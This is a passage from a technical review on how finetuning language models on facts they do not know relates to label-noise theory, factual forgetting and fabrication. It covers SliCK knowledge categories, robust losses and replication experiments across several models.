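Under this formula, a model that always abstains on the unknown birthplaces has an average loss of 1.973 nats. A model that gives the blind guess, or any mixture of the two, has the same loss. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the general problem that a model can always fit noisy data by predicting the noisy labels directly and assuming no noise.

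A developer could break the tie by adding a slight preference for abstention. Blanchard and colleagues do something similar when they select the explanation with the most noise from all those that fit. A model that could give the correct answer with certainty would still do so, since that answer has zero loss and an abstention has a loss of $-\ln \pi(a)$. In theory, developers therefore don't need to know which questions the model can answer, but they do have to supply both $\pi$ and the preference. The scheme also fails once the model has memorized the training answers.

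The argument also leaves out the base model. The theorems describe a learner that sees only inputs and noisy labels, whereas finetuning starts from a model whose probabilities are evidence of what it has already learned. A method that uses these probabilities has outside information, so the argument doesn't rule it out. However, the probabilities can only show which targets to distrust. If developers drop all 300 unknown targets, the remaining 700 examples still contain no abstentions. The model's response to an unfamiliar question then depends on the base model's existing behavior and on how far the model generalizes from 700 confident answers.

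### Remedies that rely on the model's own predictions

Several remedies do without a noise matrix and treat a low predicted probability as a sign that a label may be wrong. Zhang and Sabuncu change the loss to

$$L_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target. This approaches the log loss as $q$ goes to 0. At $q = 1$ it is $1-p$, which is the mean absolute error up to a constant factor. The slope with respect to the target's score is $-p^q(1-p)$, or the slope of the log loss multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.7$, a target with probability 0.001 has a slope of size 0.008 instead of 0.999, while one with probability 0.9 has 0.093 instead of 0.1. Known targets then pull about twelve times as hard as unknown ones, where under log loss they pull a tenth as hard.

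Mean absolute error has the strongest guarantee. If the noise is uniform over $c$ classes and its rate is below $(c-1)/c$, the best classifier for the clean data also minimizes the loss on the noisy data. But training with it is slow because, unlike log loss, it doesn't give difficult examples more weight. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a network trained with it peaked at 38.29% test accuracy within 2,000 passes through the data, while one trained with log loss reached 39.92% after 7. Zhang and Sabuncu therefore recommend intermediate values of $q$. They also propose a truncated version that ignores any target whose predicted probability is below a threshold, which they set at 0.5.

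The guarantee assumes that the most common label for a kind of input is the right one. Unknown targets violate this assumption. A model that can't tell the questions apart minimizes the average of $L_q$ by making a blind guess with probabilities proportional to $\pi(a)^{1/(1-q)}$. For the birthplaces and $q = 0.7$, it would give the United States a probability of 85%, although that answer is right only 30% of the time. A robust loss could therefore reduce memorization and still make fabrications more confident.

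*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) drops suspicious examples instead of down-weighting them. It trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its loss is smallest and gives them to the other to train on. The two networks tend to make different mistakes, so each is less likely to reinforce its own. The method keeps nearly every example at first, then raises the share it drops over ten passes through the data until that share equals the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assume is known.

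On MNIST with 45% of the labels in each class changed to one other class, ordinary training reached 56.52% accuracy and co-teaching reached 87.63%. Patrini and colleagues' forward correction, using an estimated noise transition matrix, reached only 0.24%. With 20% of labels changed at random, forward correction did slightly better than co-teaching, at 98.80% against 97.25%.

The base model's loss is informative from the start of finetuning, so there is no need to wait for an early stage of training to make it so. Selecting examples with small loss would remove most unknown targets, but also known facts in unfamiliar phrasing. Liu and colleagues warn that such selection tends to keep easy examples from which the model has little left to learn.

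Their own method, early-learning regularization, keeps every example and adds a term to the log loss:

$$\lambda \log\big(1 - \langle p, t\rangle\big).$$

Here $t$ is a distribution over labels computed from the model's earlier outputs, and $\langle p, t\rangle$ measures how well the current prediction agrees with it. The term offsets the wrong label's effect on the gradient for mislabeled photographs and keeps the gradient from fading for correctly labeled ones. In finetuning, it should help a model keep answering "Ernest Holmes", so it is a plausible defense against factual forgetting. For Benedict, the earlier outputs were Louisiana, New Mexico and other wrong places, and the term would push the model to keep giving those answers.

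### Rival theories of memorization and error

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the best possible accuracy often requires memorization, which all these remedies treat as damage. Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model gets it right after training on that example but probably wouldn't have without it. Many datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of item, such as an uncommon bird in an odd pose, that appear only once. If another item of the same kind appears later, a model that memorized the first will do better on it. The learner can't distinguish these useful examples from outliers after seeing each only once, so it has to memorize both.

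Feldman calculates how much a learner's error increases when it doesn't fit rare samples. In one calculation, 50,000 samples come from 50,000 kinds of item whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the samples are then the only one of their kind. Each of these that a learner fails to fit adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error, where $n$ is the number of samples. With ten classes, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%. The argument also covers some wrong labels, provided the observed label is still the most likely one given everything else the learner has seen.

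On Feldman's view, a model should memorize Hubbard County, since the label is true and no other example could supply it. The benefit appears only when someone asks about Benedict again. An experiment whose test questions all concern other facts can't detect that benefit, so a drop in accuracy there wouldn't refute Feldman, though it would have to be weighed against the benefit. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to check the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare items also helps a model with new combinations of them.

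A different challenge comes from work that explains fabrication without any noise. Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. If the data contain no trace of someone's birthday, no classifier can pick the true date out of 365, and a model that generates birthdays will make corresponding errors. For arbitrary facts they extend the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to models that receive questions and may abstain. With probability at least 99%,

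$$\text{err} + \delta \;\ge\; s - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \frac{2}{m}.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the error rate, $\delta$ measures miscalibration, and $s$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of examples $N$. Every question has at least $m$ possible wrong answers. With $N$ = 100 million examples, $m$ = 364 wrong dates per person and $s$ = 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus $\delta$. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its log loss by rescaling its probabilities.

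The errors can fall on facts missing from the data rather than on those that appear once. The share of facts that appear once is an estimate, due to Alan Turing, of how much the data have missed. A model can therefore memorize everything it has seen, as Feldman recommends, and still err at this rate on the rest. Kalai and colleagues also stress that only calibrated models are bound to err. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors.

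Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce false statements, even if it gives up calibration. More training data alone won't prevent this. They assume that true statements are rare among possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so the result doesn't cover facts that a model could infer from others.

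If these results explain fabrication, a model can fabricate without unknown targets in its finetuning data. Removing those targets would do little as long as the model still answers every question, and the remedy would be to teach it to abstain. The theorem also doesn't settle how much finetuning adds to fabrication. For a finetuning set of 5,000 examples, the term with $\sqrt N$ is about 1.2, which makes the bound uninformative.

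### Six predictions

If unknown targets act on a language model as label noise acts on an image classifier, the following should hold.

1. Models fit unknown targets late. This follows from the work of Arpit and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, but unknown targets pull hard from the first step and the model has little evidence against them, so the delay may be shorter than with mislabeled photographs.

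2. Stopping early makes unknown targets harmless. The theory supports this better for factual forgetting than for fabrication, since a model can pick up the habit of guessing before it memorizes any single answer.

3. Fitting unknown targets costs accuracy on other questions. The size of the cost is uncertain. Arpit and colleagues suspect that larger networks can fit noise without disturbing what they learn from real data. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels first can either help or hurt a network on a later task.

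4. Random wrong answers do the same damage as unknown true ones. If the model has no usable information about the answers, shuffling them among the unknown questions changes nothing that it can detect. The wrong answers must come from the same pool, because a county in place of a birthday would teach the model something new.

5. The damage doesn't depend on which entities the facts concern. Arpit and colleagues note that for a network that memorizes by brute force, the content of what it stores is irrelevant. Unknown facts about villages should then do as much harm to a model's knowledge of film directors as unknown facts about film directors do.

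6. Robust losses and filtering help. They should reduce memorization and the forgetting that comes with it. They give the model no examples of abstention, so a fall in fabrication would be harder for the theory to explain, and generalized cross-entropy could make the remaining fabrications more confident.

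## Experiments that vary the share of unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues established the usual design for experiments on this question. They finetuned one base model many times on question sets of equal size, varying how many of the questions the model could already answer, and measured accuracy on questions outside the training set. The results agree with several of the six predictions, but they concern only factual forgetting, because the design cannot detect a rise in fabrication.

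### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a public dataset built from Wikidata. Each question is about one fact, such as a person's birthplace or a company's founder. The model was PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes in Google's PaLM 2 family.

To vary the share of unknown facts, Gekhman and colleagues needed a test of what the model knows. Theirs is called SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. The base model sees four solved questions about the same relation (birthplaces, for example), followed by the question under test. This happens ten times, with a different set of solved questions each time. Each prompt yields one greedy answer, for which the software always picks the most probable next token, and 16 answers sampled at random with a setting that favors probable tokens. The 170 answers place the fact in one of four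 categories:

- **HighlyKnown:** all ten greedy answers are correct, as with Ernest Holmes and Science of Mind.
- **MaybeKnown:** some of the greedy answers are correct. For the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes gave the right answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan.
- **WeaklyKnown:** no greedy answer is correct, but at least one sampled answer is. Asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, the model's greedy answers included film director and actor, and its sampled answers included musician and the correct one, journalist.
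- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers is correct, as with Benedict and Hubbard County.

Of the 81,700 training questions available, 34% were Unknown. The share ranged across relations from 5% for "Which country is X located in?" to 54% for "Where was X educated?".

### How the training runs worked

EntityQuestions has 24 relations. Gekhman and colleagues chose 12 at random for training and held out 7 others to see whether any damage would spread to them. They dropped the remaining 5 because they were too close to the training relations. Knowing where someone died, for instance, may help a model guess where they were born. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so a model could not pass the test by memorizing the training set.

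Every training set had 6,142 questions and the same mix of relations, whatever its share of unknown facts. Otherwise, the sets with more unknown facts would also have had more questions about birthplaces and fewer about countries. Each run updated all the model's parameters over 50 epochs, or passes through the data. By then the model answered every training question correctly, a point the researchers call convergence. The early stopping point was the epoch with the best accuracy on a separate development set, which came after 5 to 10 epochs.

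Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts, which are necessarily unknown to the model, but decided against it. A fact about an invented person is unusual, since most new facts concern subjects that already appeared in the model's training data. And a false birthplace for Barack Obama would contradict a known fact rather than add a new one.

### Neutral at first, harmful later

Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, however long the training lasted. But a set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could itself lower accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues therefore deleted the unknown examples from each set and trained on the rest. At early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. At convergence, models trained with the unknown examples did clearly worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

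The difference arises because the models learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. At early stopping, they had fitted most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Accuracy on other questions declined as the models fitted the rest. Models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence, so training longer does not by itself cause the decline.

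To measure the relationship, Gekhman and colleagues recorded the test accuracy after each epoch for every training set and fitted a linear regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kn}}\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} + \beta_{\text{unk}}\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has fitted so far. The estimates were $\beta_0 = 36.9$, $\beta_{\text{kn}} = 7.3$ and $\beta_{\text{unk}} = -8.3$, with $R^2 = 0.86$. On the seven held-out relations, they were $\beta_{\text{kn}} = 3.2$ and $\beta_{\text{unk}} = -3.0$, with $R^2 = 0.95$.

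For a training set in which half the facts are unknown, the regression predicts that a model that has fitted the known half will lose $0.5 \times 8.3 = 4.15$ points by going on to fit the unknown half. Measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. For a set made up entirely of unknown facts, the regression predicts a loss of 8.3 points, but accuracy fell by 11.7, from 37.5% to 25.8%. The loss seems to grow faster than linearly once no known facts remain.

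Gekhman and colleagues also trained on each category separately. The table gives percent accuracy at early stopping and, after the arrow, at convergence.

| Training facts | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
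| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Between early stopping and convergence, the model trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8% accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. The category sizes in the 10,481-question test set imply that it lost about 980 correct answers on HighlyKnown questions and 440 on MaybeKnown ones, and gained about 200 on WeaklyKnown and Unknown questions combined.

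### What this means for the six predictions

The results support prediction 1, that models fit unknown targets late, and prediction 3, that fitting them lowers accuracy on other questions. They also support the part of prediction 6 about filtering, although filtering did not help when the developer stopped training early.

Prediction 2, that early stopping makes unknown targets harmless, holds for factual forgetting, but the experiment can't test it for fabrication. None of the training sets contained an abstention, and Gekhman and colleagues found that the model trained on the half-unknown set answered 100% of the test questions. No model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. Nearly every Unknown question therefore led to a fabrication, whichever facts the model had trained on, so the fabrication rate had little room to rise.

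The held-out relations are evidence against a strong form of prediction 5, that the subject of the unknown facts makes no difference. Damage spread to relations the model was not trained on, so learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at naming the author of a book. But the loss there was at most 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. The benefit of known facts was also smaller on the held-out relations, by a similar proportion. Gekhman and colleagues take the spread as a sign that the model learned a general behavior of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. But the data would look the same if training had damaged stored facts beyond the trained relations.

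Prediction 4 concerns random wrong answers, and every answer in these training sets was true.

The regression also has limits as evidence about causes. It pools checkpoints from the same runs, and successive checkpoints of one model are nearly identical, so the high $R^2$ rests on fewer independent observations than the number of checkpoints suggests. Within a run, the number of unknown examples fitted also rises with other quantities, such as how far the parameters have moved from their starting values. The comparison with filtered training sets is stronger evidence because it shows that the presence of unknown examples causes the late decline, but it doesn't show that storing their answers causes the harm. Unknown targets keep a large gradient for many epochs, and the resulting updates could disturb other facts even if the model never memorized the new ones.

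### Why half-known facts make better training data

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% accuracy at early stopping, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown facts, which the model knows most reliably. If targets were simply clean or noisy, the HighlyKnown facts would have made the best training set. About four fifths of the 3.1-point difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, on which accuracy was 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown facts and 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was practically the same.

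The log loss may explain this. If the model already gives an answer a probability near 1, the slope $p - 1$ is near zero, and the model learns little from the example apart from the format. The model gives a MaybeKnown answer a lower probability but still stores it, so training can improve its retrieval of such facts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model needs these examples in training to handle similar ones later. Kaplan and colleagues, who reproduced the forgetting result on smaller open models, also found that training on HighlyKnown facts alone cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 16% to under 5%.

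This complicates any remedy that treats a high loss as a sign of noise. A strict filter would remove MaybeKnown facts along with the unknown ones and keep the HighlyKnown facts, which are worse training data than the MaybeKnown facts. Liu and colleagues had warned of this problem. SliCK counts WeaklyKnown facts as known, but they behaved like a milder form of noise. Training on them to convergence cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.0% to 73.5%.

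The advantage of half-known facts may not hold for every model. In *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested four models from three families and found that the best level of prior knowledge of the training facts depended on the model.

### Does the test find facts that the model lacks?

These conclusions depend on SliCK sorting the facts correctly, which Gekhman and colleagues checked in three ways. First, models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly after finetuning, which suggests that they knew few of the answers. Second, the researchers compared SliCK with P(True), a method that scores a proposed answer by the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is true. When both methods marked the same share of questions as unknown, models later correctly answered considerably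 more of the questions marked by P(True) than of those marked by SliCK. Third, the researchers examined 100 answers that automatic grading had rejected for not matching the reference exactly. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases, and four were more or less specific than the reference.

The low accuracy after finetuning shows that the model still can't produce these answers, but it may hold them in some form. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for this hidden knowledge in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from four EntityQuestions relations and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. Some of their methods for ranking the answers used only the model's output probabilities, including P(True). Another used a probe, a linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations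 and estimates whether an answer is correct. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer ranked higher.

By this measure, the probe found on average 40% more knowledge than the best ranking based on output probabilities, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about a sixth of these cases (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, which counts as knowledge by this measure.

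One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", a probability close to zero. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first. Some of the 9% may be luck, since the probe only had to rank the correct answer above the wrong answers that the model happened to produce. The models had already been finetuned to follow instructions, so the fraction may differ for base models like PaLM 2-S.

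Calderon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while the share that a model had stored but could not recall grew to as much as 40%. In the strongest models, obscurity mainly affects recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. An "unknown" label is therefore more likely to be correct for a small model than for a large one.

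SliCK can also make the opposite mistake and count a lucky guess as knowledge. Suppose a model has no information about Scott McGrew but gives "journalist" a probability of 1%, because some people are journalists. The chance that it produces this answer at least once in 160 samples is $1 - 0.99^{160}$, or about 80%, and SliCK would then classify the fact as WeaklyKnown. This could be one reason WeaklyKnown facts are poor training data. It may also help explain why so few questions about countries were classified as Unknown, since there are far fewer possible countries than birthplaces. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* follows SliCK but has only three categories, with no separate one for weak knowledge.

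In that 2025 paper, a fact counts as MaybeKnown if the model gets it right even some of the time, so the category can include facts the model guessed by luck as well as facts it half knows.

### If some unknown targets are only hard to recall

Hidden knowledge would change how to read the regression. Suppose that a sixth of SliCK's Unknown facts are stored but hard to recall, and that fitting them helps as much as fitting known facts does. The coefficient of −8.3 is then an average over two kinds of example, and the coefficient $x$ for facts that are really missing follows from

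$$\tfrac{5}{6}\,x + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 7.3 = -8.3,$$

which gives $x = -11.4$. Missing facts would do more harm than the published figure implies. The assumption is generous, though, because WeaklyKnown facts are also hard to recall and training on them did harm.

Hidden facts may also be easier to learn. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports on models finetuned to match biomedical terms with their identifiers. For one of the two vocabularies, latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of which facts a model learned. If the same holds for EntityQuestions, the few unknown examples that PaLM 2-S had fitted by early stopping would include disproportionately many hidden facts. That could partly explain why unknown examples looked neutral at that point.

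If a model has stored a fact but does not recall it directly, replacing the target with "I don't know" trains the model to deny knowing something it has stored. SliCK prompts the model to answer immediately, but Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that letting it reason first is a better test of whether a fact is stored. In models built for reasoning, this recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of those that were not stored.

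The same uncertainty affects the measurement of forgetting. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on a subset of TriviaQA questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8% after SFT. Its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, and the first token of the correct answer stayed near the top of its predictions. A finetuned model may therefore still encode facts that it no longer produces. Gekhman and colleagues count a lost answer as a hallucination whether or not the model still encodes the fact, and leave the distinction to future research.

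### Replications with other models

Researchers can avoid most of the measurement problem by first teaching a model the facts that will count as known. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on reworded biographies of 2,000 of them. The known facts for finetuning came from half of these 2,000 people, and the test questions came from the other half. The unknown facts came from the 1,000 people left out of this training.

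A baseline model, finetuned for three epochs on known facts only, answered 54.9% of the test questions about birth years correctly. When the birth years in the finetuning data came from unknown people instead, accuracy fell to 25.2%. Accuracy on each of the other three attributes fell similarly when that attribute's facts came from unknown people. As before, the damage spread to other types of fact but was much smaller there. Accuracy on the attributes that kept their known facts fell by about three points at most, and accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

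Dang and colleagues then replaced between 5% and 100% of the facts about one attribute with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts about that attribute, accuracy declined slowly at first and then sharply once unknown facts dominated. When they removed the remaining known facts, accuracy was much lower even at small shares, although 5% of the attribute's facts then made up less than 2% of the training set. They conclude that the share of unknown facts within a type matters more than the overall share. They found the same pattern with real facts from EntityQuestions.

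This fits the theory of label noise well. The corrections that Natarajan and colleagues derived depend on the noise rate for each kind of label, and a high rate for one kind can do severe damage even if the average is low. However, a simpler explanation for part of the effect is that removing the known facts about universities also removes the model's practice in recalling such facts, which might lower accuracy even without any unknown facts.

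The timing fits the PaLM 2-S results less well. The damage appeared after three epochs, but Dang and colleagues say the model needs 20 to learn most of its training facts, including the unknown ones. Some forgetting therefore seems to have come before most of the memorization, whereas unknown examples neither helped nor hurt PaLM 2-S until it fitted them. The difference may be due to how well the model knew the test facts. Some had appeared in as few as five rewordings, and the baseline model answered only about half of the questions correctly, so these facts resemble MaybeKnown ones more than HighlyKnown ones. When PaLM 2-S was trained only on unknown facts, it too was already worse on MaybeKnown questions at early stopping.

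Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, finetuned five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on facts about places that the models knew to different degrees. They sorted the facts into five levels by how often the base model completed them correctly, from never to more than three quarters of the time, and trained on each level for one epoch. With 1,920 training examples, Llama-3-8B averaged 45.5% accuracy when the training facts were ones it had never completed correctly, 57.5% when they came from the middle level and 53.9% when they were the best-known facts. Llama-3-70B showed the same order, with 40.8%, 54.9% and 51.8%. These results support the finding that partly known facts make the best training data.

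On the test facts that each model knew best, training on unknown rather than well-known facts lowered Llama-3-8B's score by about 10 points and Llama-3-70B's by about 18. On topics outside the training data, the drops were about 8 and 7 points, respectively. These results give little support to Arpit and colleagues' suspicion that noise harms larger networks less.

Ye and colleagues also found a decline that label noise doesn't explain. Regardless of how well the model already knew the facts, accuracy peaked at 240 training examples and tended to fall as more were added. The decline was steepest with unknown facts, where Llama-3-8B scored 8.9% lower with 1,920 examples than with 240. But PaLM 2-S lost almost no accuracy in long training on 6,142 known facts. Some of the damage that accompanies unknown targets in the Llama models may therefore come from finetuning itself.

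## Experiments that change the labels on unknown questions

In the last section's experiments, every answer was true and only the share of unknown facts varied. Other researchers have kept the questions the same and changed the target answers. This tests more directly whether a model responds to the truth of an answer or only to how well it could have predicted that answer. It can also reveal changes in fabrication, because some of these training sets contain abstentions.

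### Models copy the targets of unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues tested whether real models move towards the blind guess, the answer distribution that minimizes the loss when a model can't tell unknown questions apart. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, each with options A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model, after seeing a few solved examples, gave the correct letter a probability below about 70% (a log loss above 0.36). Half of the training questions were familiar and half unfamiliar.

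One experiment compared two models finetuned on different training sets. In the first set, all four answer letters were equally common as targets. In the second, the letters were equally common on familiar questions, but the targets on unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

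This result supports the assumption, used to derive the blind guess, that a model can tell unknown questions from known ones. Across the whole uneven training set, B and C each made up 37.5% of the targets, and A and D 12.5% each. A model that couldn't recognize unfamiliar questions would have defaulted to those proportions. Kang and colleagues note that networks without pretraining also default to a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, but their constant reflects the whole training set.

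The second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers. The base model answered each question 12 times, and the question counted as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. Kang and colleagues then trained three models:

- One model received the true answer to every question.
- Another received true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones.
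- A control model received the same number of "I don't know" targets, placed at random.

As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers, and the model trained to abstain on unfamiliar questions replied "I don't know" more often. The control model's responses did not vary with familiarity, although it was trained on just as many abstentions.

The theory of label noise predicts this pattern. Suppose the developers want abstentions on exactly the unfamiliar questions, and the control set has a share $r$ of abstentions. An intended abstention then appears as an answer with probability $1-r$, and an intended answer as an abstention with probability $r$. The two noise rates sum to 1, so by Natarajan and colleagues' analysis the labels carry no information about the intended ones. The same holds when every target is a true answer. Only the set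 with abstentions on unfamiliar questions is free of noise, and only the model trained on it learned when to abstain.

This is good evidence that the targets on unfamiliar questions control how a model handles other unfamiliar questions, but weaker evidence that true answers increase fabrication. None of the SFT runs used familiar questions alone, so the results don't show how often the model would have fabricated without the unfamiliar questions. The familiarity test was also loose. A TriviaQA question could count as unfamiliar even if the base model answered it correctly in five of 12 attempts, and Gekhman and colleagues would have classed such a fact as known.

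### True answers against the model's own mistakes

Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with abstentions. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, replaced such answers with incorrect ones to which the model already assigned a probability above 0.5. They measured this probability with a prompt that included five solved examples before each question. The questions were multiple-choice and covered medicine, history, engineering and law. They tested four base models: LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B.

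For each model and subject, the researchers built three training sets of equal size. That size ranged from 534 to 2,518 questions across models and subjects. The "harmonious" set had questions the model answered correctly, with the true answers as targets. The "incompatible" set had questions it answered wrongly, also with the true answers as targets. The "self-aligning" set had the same questions as the incompatible set, but with the model's own wrong answers as targets.

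If the truth of the targets matters most, training on the incompatible set should work better than training on the self-aligning set, in which every answer is false. If predictability matters more, the self-aligning set should work better. Suppose a model gives the false option A a probability of 0.6 and the correct option C a probability of 0.1. The slope of the log loss with respect to the target's logit has a magnitude of 0.4 for A and 0.9 for C, so training on the true answer changes the model much more.

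The self-aligning set did better. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over the incompatible set, in percentage points.

| Training set | New questions from the same source | MMLU, same subject | MMLU, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious (true, believed) | 11.3 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Self-aligning (false, believed) | 5.3 | 9.8 | 7.0 |

Training on the false answers gave the higher score in 45 of the 48 comparisons. The three exceptions were all among the two smaller LLaMA models, and the largest gap in those was 4.8 points, on MMLU engineering questions. After training on the incompatible set in engineering, LLaMA-2-7B scored 28.3% on other MMLU subjects, where guessing would give about 25%. It scored 40.4% after training on the harmonious set.

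These results suggest that a true answer can do more harm than a false one if it is less predictable to the model. But they apply poorly to the case of Benedict and Hubbard County, for which the base model had no settled answer. In the experiments, each incompatible target contradicted an answer to which the model gave a probability above 0.5. The model therefore contained evidence against the target, just as a photograph of a dog contains evidence against the label "cat".

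Selecting the questions this way also creates a pattern in the incompatible set, where the model's most probable option is always wrong. The model can therefore lower its loss by making that option less probable on every question, which would reduce accuracy on questions it used to get right, even if it memorized nothing. In the harmonious and self-aligning sets, the most probable option always matches the target. Some of the gap may therefore come from the model learning a misleading rule rather than from noise.

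The explanations that accompanied the answers also differed. The base model wrote the explanations for its own wrong answers, while those for true answers came from the medical dataset or from GPT-3.5, so their wording was probably less familiar to the model. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that such differences can matter a great deal. It finds that training on a stronger model's solutions to reasoning problems can work better than training on human-written ones, even when the stronger model's final answers are wrong. Paraphrasing the human solutions to sound more like the model's output also improved results. Explanations in the harmonious and incompatible sets came from the same sources, so wording can't explain the gap between those two sets, though they contain different questions.

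In a further experiment, Ren and colleagues kept both the questions and the true answers of the incompatible set, but added a short piece of evidence for each answer, written by GPT-3.5, to the training prompt. The model could then work out the target from the prompt. The test prompts included no such evidence. Average accuracy rose from 32.5% to 40.7% for LLaMA-2-7B, from 36.4% to 45.8% for LLaMA-2-13B and from 37.9% to 41.9% for Mistral-7B.

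This is the stronger evidence for predictability, because the answers are identical and true in both conditions. The comparison isn't perfect, because the new training set also left out the explanations, so the model no longer had to reproduce the unfamiliar facts in them. But both changes remove unpredictable tokens from the targets, so an effect from either would support predictability.

Ren and colleagues mixed true answers from the incompatible set with the model's own wrong answers, and some mixture usually beat either set alone. They conclude that finetuning works best when it leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Across 96 finetuned models, those whose ranking of the options stayed closer to the base model's tended to score higher. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.82 for Mistral-7B, but for LLaMA-2-7B it was at most 0.27 and not statistically significant.

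One of Ren and colleagues' measurements complicates this conclusion. For both smaller LLaMA models, training on the self-aligning set moved the predicted probabilities further from the base model's than training on the incompatible set did. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was 0.93 with the self-aligning set and 0.51 with the incompatible set. They attribute this to sharpening, in which the model gives too much probability to the answers that were already most likely. Sharpening need not reduce accuracy, since the most likely answer stays the same, but it would raise that answer's probability even when it is wrong. As with robust losses, protecting existing answers could therefore make fabrication worse. The accuracy scores can't show whether it did, because they don't separate questions the model answered correctly before finetuning from questions it could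 never answer correctly.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

To see how closely unknown facts resemble ordinary noise, we need to know how language models learn wrong labels. In an early study, *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) used BERT, a pretrained model that researchers usually finetune to classify text. They trained it to tag names in news text as people, places, organizations or other entities, after randomly permuting up to half of the labels.

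Training went through three phases. BERT learned the general patterns within the first few epochs, and accuracy then stayed level for several more without the model fitting the wrong labels. It memorized them only after this plateau, and accuracy on new text fell. With 30% noise, performance on the plateau was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. The same network without pretraining had no such plateau. During BERT's plateau, wrong labels had such high losses that simple clustering by loss identified them with an F1 score above 90% (F1 combines the share of wrong labels found with the share of flagged labels that were wrong).

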